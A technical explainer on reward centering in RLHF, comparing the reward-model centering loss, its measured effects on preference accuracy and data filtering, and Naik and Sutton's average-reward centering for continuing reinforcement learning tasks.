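| HelpSteer2, milder differences between users | 70.9% | 70.9% | 66.5% | 71.6% |
| HelpSteer2, sharper differences between users | 65.4% | 65.5% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 100 labels per user | 69.5% | 69.4% | 63.7% | 70.7% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 labels per user | 69.0% | 69.1% | 62.5% | 70.9% |

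The Reddit users are real, while the HelpSteer2 users are simulated. Each simulated user gives different weights to qualities that people had rated, such as correctness and verbosity.

When training used only labeled data, centering changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Adding unlabeled data without centering lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points, presumably because the offsets led to many wrong labels. With centering, the same data raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The benefit was less certain for new users, who had labeled only a few pairs and whom the model hadn't seen in its main training. Their gains ranged from 0.0 to 0.6 points, and only one of the four was clearly above zero.

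Xu and colleagues also derive why centering should help here. Let m be the midpoint of a pair's two scores and L_BT the average Bradley-Terry loss. Let L_cross be the average loss when the preferred response comes from one pair and the rejected response from another, for the same user. Then

L_cross ≤ L_BT + Var(m)/4.

As the midpoints vary less, the loss between prompts must either approach the loss within prompts or fall below it. In separate tests using only labeled data, L_cross on held-out pairs fell at every weight tried, from 0.0001 to 1, on both datasets and with all five random seeds.

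The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs also improved slightly at their weight of 0.01, by 0.0064 on HelpSteer2 and 0.0021 on Reddit. One possible reason is that the penalty discourages the model from relying on features that both responses share, which don't help identify the better one. At a weight of 1, however, the loss rose by 0.066 on HelpSteer2 and 0.078 on Reddit. EasyDeL's default of 0.1 corresponds to 0.4 on this scale. The comparison is rough, because the effect of a weight depends on the size of the scores, but it gives little reason to start that high.

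These results may not carry over to ordinary reward-model training, because Xu and colleagues trained only a small layer on top of the frozen representations of an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. They also did not optimize a policy against the resulting model, so the experiments provide no evidence about reward hacking.

L_cross also has a limitation as a measure of success between prompts. Like the centering loss, it treats every pair as equally good overall, so an excellent response that lost to an even better one should still score below a terrible response that beat another terrible one. This works for predicting whether a response won its own comparison, but not for judging how good the response is.

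### When the offset carries information

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested centering against human ratings of quality. The task was dataset filtering, in which a reward model scores responses to many prompts and a developer keeps the highest-scoring ones. In the main test, they took 1,512 responses to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the top-scoring 30%.

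They then centered the scores after training. For each prompt, two small language models wrote twelve reference answers, and the researchers subtracted the mean score of those answers from each candidate's score. This removes the prompt offset without changing the order of the responses to any one prompt.

Centering made the selected responses worse for all six main reward models. With the raw scores, their average helpfulness was between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. Centering lowered it by 0.07 to 0.33 points, which removed most of the advantage over random selection for the worst-affected model. Two commercial language models used as judges also selected worse responses after centering.

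This happens because some prompts have better answers than others. A simple factual question might get four good answers, while a request for information that no model has might get four bad ones. About 26% of the variation in the HelpSteer ratings was between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's mean discards that difference, so the best of four bad answers can displace the worst of four good ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the responses centering brought in had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, while those it pushed out averaged 3.15 to 3.31.

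The offset need not be random, even though the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't constrain it. A reward model computes its score from features that distinguish good answers from bad ones, so if all the answers to a prompt have those features, they will probably all score high. Three of the six models were trained on pairwise preferences, and centering lowered their results by 0.15 to 0.33 points, at least as much as for nearly all of the models trained on individual ratings.

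Centering also made selection worse on measures other than helpfulness. On IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, it lowered the share of selected responses that passed by 6 to 11 percentage points. In a test with news summaries, selection got worse for five of the six models, clearly for four of them, and stayed about the same for the sixth.

Subtracting a mean after training differs from using the centering loss. The subtraction removes the offset on the same prompts whose responses are being selected, and the result depends on which models wrote the reference answers. The centering loss pulls the midpoint of each training pair's rewards towards zero, and its effect on new prompts depends on how well the model generalizes, so it might leave some of the useful information in place.

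Another experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski comes closer to the centering loss. They trained reward models on ratings with a separate loss term for each prompt's mean score,

(r̄ − t)²,

where r̄ is the mean score of the responses to a prompt and t is a target. If every prompt has two responses and a target of zero, this is the centering loss divided by four. They tried the responses' true mean rating as the target, then the same ratings shuffled between prompts, and finally no such term at all.

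With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training on the true targets led to selected data rated 0.12 points higher than training with no target and 0.11 points higher than training on shuffled targets. The model trained without a target ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), so choosing a model by accuracy, the usual measure, would have meant choosing the one that selected worse data. The researchers did not try a target of zero for every prompt. A zero target seems unlikely to help here, since it gives the model no information about which prompts have good answers.

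The choice of data probably explains part of the contrast with PerSPL. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the average rating hardly differs between prompts in HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets in PerSPL's ablation, so treating all its prompts as equally well answered loses little.

### When to use it

The best reason to use the centering loss is to train an ensemble that combines scores by their median, their minimum, or their mean minus the standard deviation. TRL's recommended coefficient of 0.01 is a reasonable starting point. Even small offsets can matter, so a developer should check each member's score midpoints on held-out pairs before relying on the combined scores.

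The centering loss is unnecessary even for an ensemble if the system always has several responses to the same prompt, because the system can instead subtract each member's mean score over those responses. It has to do this before combining the scores. With a median, the combined scores for different responses can come from different members, so subtracting a mean afterward can't remove each member's offset.

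Centering also makes sense for a score threshold meant to separate responses that would win a typical comparison on their prompt from those that would lose, as in PerSPL's labeling step. It makes less sense for a threshold on absolute quality or for choosing the best data across prompts, where the offset may be informative. Ratings of individual responses are a better basis for those tasks because they show which prompts have good answers.

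The centering loss can be left off for best-of-n with one reward model, since all the candidates share the same offset. It can also be left off for reinforcement learning methods that compare each response with others to the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that TRL also supports, samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so the offset cancels and doesn't affect the update. Centered rewards could make methods that learn a baseline instead more stable, but any gain is likely to be small because the baseline can also learn the offset.

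## How does it differ from Naik and Sutton's reward centering?

The two methods share a name but solve different problems. The centering loss changes a reward model while it learns from preference pairs. Naik, Wan, Tomar and Sutton's average-reward centering subtracts a running average from the rewards while an agent learns to act, without changing the reward function. They designed it for tasks that never end, where it removes a large constant that slows learning. A language model's response ends, so that constant doesn't arise in RLHF.

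### The constant in every value

*Reward Centering* studies tasks with no final step, such as deciding, job after job, which requests a set of servers should accept. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Total reward can grow forever, so Naik and colleagues judge a policy π, here the agent's rule for picking actions, by its average reward per step, r(π).

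Many algorithms pursue this goal indirectly, by estimating the discounted value of each state, which is the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the agent looks. A reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of its size at γ = 0.9 and about 60% at γ = 0.99.

Naik and colleagues start from a 1962 result by the mathematician David Blackwell, which splits a state's value into three terms:

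v(s) = r(π)/(1 − γ) + ṽ(s) + e(s).

The term r(π)/(1 − γ) is the discounted return the agent would get if the reward at every step were exactly the average, and it is the same for all states. The differential value ṽ(s) is how much more or less than this the agent can expect when it starts from s. The error e(s) vanishes as γ approaches 1.

Their example has three states in a cycle, from A to B to C and back to A. The step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other two give 0, so the average reward is 1 and the constant is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Subtracting this constant from the discounted values gives the centered values.

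| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, γ = 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 |
| Value, γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Centered value, γ = 0.9 | 1.07 | −1.03 | −0.04 |
| Centered value, γ = 0.99 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

These are the paper's figures, and a few are slightly off in the last digit. The exact value of A is 3/(1 − γ³), so at γ = 0.99 the values of the three states are 101.007, 98.997 and 99.997.

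An agent chooses between actions by comparing their values, so only the differences matter, and here they are never much more than 2. Learning algorithms usually start with estimates near zero, so without centering, the estimate for each state has to climb to about 100 separately, and a 2% error in one estimate is enough to hide the differences. Centering lets the agent learn the constant once, so its value estimates only have to capture the differences.

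Centering also removes the effect of adding a constant to every reward. Adding c to every reward raises every value by c + γc + γ²c + …, which equals c/(1 − γ). If every reward in the example were 5 points higher, the values at γ = 0.99 would rise by 500. The average reward would also rise by 5, so the centered rewards and values would stay the same.

### Two ways to estimate the average

The agent doesn't know its average reward and has to estimate it. Simple centering keeps a running average R̄, which it updates after each reward R:

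R̄ ← R̄ + ω(R − R̄),

where ω is a small step size. The agent then learns from R − R̄ instead of R.

This works well when the agent is evaluating the policy it follows. Off-policy algorithms learn about one policy while another chooses the actions, so the running average estimates the wrong policy's reward. In one test, the policy under evaluation had an average reward of 0.25, but the policy collecting the data went more often towards the higher-reward end of a row of states, and R̄ settled at around 0.5. An error of k in the average causes an error of k/(1 − γ) in every value, so at γ = 0.99 the values would be 25 points too low.

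Value-based centering updates the average with the temporal-difference error instead, which compares the estimated value V(S) of a state with what the agent finds one step later, in state S′:

δ = R − R̄ + γV(S′) − V(S), and R̄ ← R̄ + ωδ.

In the off-policy test, which also weighted each update by how likely the evaluated policy was to take the action, this estimate came much closer to 0.25. A poor estimate doesn't necessarily prevent learning. An algorithm without centering is equivalent to one whose estimate is always zero, and in small problems it still learns the right values eventually.

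### What the experiments found

Naik and colleagues' main tests use Q-learning, an off-policy algorithm that estimates a value for each action in each state. In one task the agent accepts or rejects jobs for a set of servers and earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for each job it accepts, depending on the job's priority. Without centering, the learned values were about 27 at γ = 0.9, 268 at γ = 0.99 and 1,434 at γ = 0.999. With value-based centering they were 0.12, 0.42 and 0.51.

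The uncentered values at γ = 0.9 and 0.99 both imply an average reward of about 2.7, which would put the values at γ = 0.999 near 2,700. They reached only about half of that, which suggests they were still rising when training stopped after 80,000 steps. The agent's performance fits this explanation, since without centering it got worse as γ approached 1. With centering, the agent matched or beat the uncentered version at every γ. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to all rewards changed how the uncentered agent learned but made little difference to the centered one.

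*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) reports a larger test with neural networks. It used 15 robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator and six Atari games, modified so that the agent's experience never ends. The table shows the average gain in reward from centering, relative to the uncentered algorithm's improvement over random actions.

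| Algorithm and tasks | Value-based centering | Simple centering |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, robots | 51% | 17% |
| TD3, robots | 22% | 15% |
| SAC, robots | 158% | 92% |
| PPO, robots | 9% | 5% |
| DQN, Atari | 11% | 9% |
| SAC, Atari | 22% | 1% |
| PPO, Atari | 19% | 18% |

SAC's average gain of 158% across the 15 robot tasks is misleading, because it gained 2,273% on Swimmer and only about 7% on average on the other 14. Simple centering did better than the theory suggests it should with off-policy algorithms, which include all of those tested except PPO.

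Centering protected the agents almost completely from shifted rewards. When Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward, DDPG lost 93% of its advantage over random actions on a running task, while the centered version changed by about 2%. Centering protected the agents less reliably from a high discount factor. When γ rose from 0.99 to 0.999, DDPG lost 75% on one humanoid task without centering and 3% with it. But on another task, in which a humanoid must stand up, SAC lost about half its performance with or without centering. Wan and colleagues suspect this is because none of the algorithms had really solved that task at γ = 0.99.

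Later work supports these results, with some complications. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, found that SAC with simple centering was less sensitive to γ, especially near 1, than the standard version of SAC for tasks that end. They had made other changes to SAC as well, which may have contributed. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, point out that the temporal-difference error can be computed either from the gap between a prediction and its target or from how far the prediction moves after an update. The two agree when the agent keeps its values in a table but can differ in neural networks. The choice can affect algorithms that use the error to compute something else, as value-based centering does when it updates the average reward.

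### Why neither method can replace the other in RLHF

Naik and colleagues warn that their method does not directly apply to tasks that end. In their example, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is the fastest route. The average reward is −1, and subtracting it makes every reward zero. All routes then look equally good, and the agent has no reason to reach the goal. They mention experiments in which subtracting a well-chosen constant helped in some tasks that end, but they don't expect it to help in general.

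Writing a response is a task that ends. *Back to Basics* (2024), a study of reinforcement learning methods for language models, notes that the reward model scores only the finished response, so the whole response can count as a single action. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, virtually all RLHF implementations set γ to 1. The formula r(π)/(1 − γ) would then divide by zero, but the sum of rewards is finite because the response stops, so there is no large constant to remove.

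Subtracting an average at every token would change the task. Suppose responses average 200 tokens and a score of 2, so the average reward is 0.01 per token. Subtracting this from every token takes 2 points from a 200-token response and 4 from a 400-token response, so the longer one needs a score 2 points higher to match the shorter one. If the average score were negative, the same subtraction would reward the policy for padding its answers.

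A developer could instead subtract a running average once per response. This is harmless and can make learning steadier, but it doesn't remove offsets that differ between prompts, and neither did the global means that early OpenAI teams subtracted.

The centering loss can't replace Naik and Sutton's method either. In most endless tasks the environment supplies the rewards, so there is no reward model to train. Even with a learned reward, centering the pairs at zero would not keep the average reward at zero as the agent improves. An average of 0.6 per step would add 60 to every value at γ = 0.99. Naik and Sutton's running estimate follows the agent's average as it changes, so a robot that works without end and learns its reward from human comparisons could use both methods.

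| | Centering loss | Average-reward centering |
|---|---|---|
| What it centers | The two scores in each preference pair | The rewards an agent receives |
| Stage | Training the reward model | Training the agent |
| Distribution | Pairs of responses that people compared | The agent's own stream of experience |
| Problem it solves | Offsets that differ between prompts and between reward models | A large constant in every value estimate |
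| Reward function | Learned, and the loss changes it | Usually fixed by the task, and the method doesn't change it |

### A third operation with the same name

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a long textbook-style survey, uses "reward centering" for something else again. He defines it as subtracting the policy's mean reward for the prompt:

r(x, y) − E[r(x, y′)], where the policy writes y′.

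He then says, incorrectly, that TRL implements this with `center_rewards_coefficient`. That parameter sets the weight of the centering loss, which uses the responses in the preference data and does not use the policy.

The two operations also produce different scores. If a response scores 3 and the policy averages 2 on that prompt, Roitman's formula gives the response 1. If training then raises the policy's average to 2.8, the same response gets 0.2, although the reward model hasn't changed. With the centering loss, a response's score doesn't change once the reward model is trained.

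Roitman describes TRL's term as a penalty on non-zero mean rewards. This is also imprecise, because the term penalizes each pair separately, even when the overall mean is zero. His code example confusingly sets the parameter under the comment "Margin loss", which is the name of a different option.

Subtracting the policy's mean is still a useful operation, and the group average that GRPO subtracts is an estimate of that mean. As Roitman explains elsewhere in the survey, GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so each response gets

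(rᵢ − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which *Aligning to What?* (2025) describes, subtracts the mean of the other k − 1 responses instead. This equals rᵢ − μ multiplied by k/(k − 1), so apart from scale the two methods center rewards in the same way.

Unlike the centering loss, both work on the policy's own responses and leave the reward model unchanged. They also serve a different purpose from average-reward centering, which makes value estimates easier to learn. Naik and colleagues point out that the large constant cancels anyway when an algorithm subtracts a state's value from an action's value, but the algorithm still has to learn both values first. GRPO doesn't learn value estimates, so it wouldn't benefit from making them easier to learn.

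Subtracting the mean reward of a whole training batch is the closest RLHF comes to average-reward centering, and Roitman also gives a formula for this. Like subtracting any average across prompts, it leaves each prompt's own offset in place, so training can make every response to a prompt with a high offset more likely, regardless of the response's quality.
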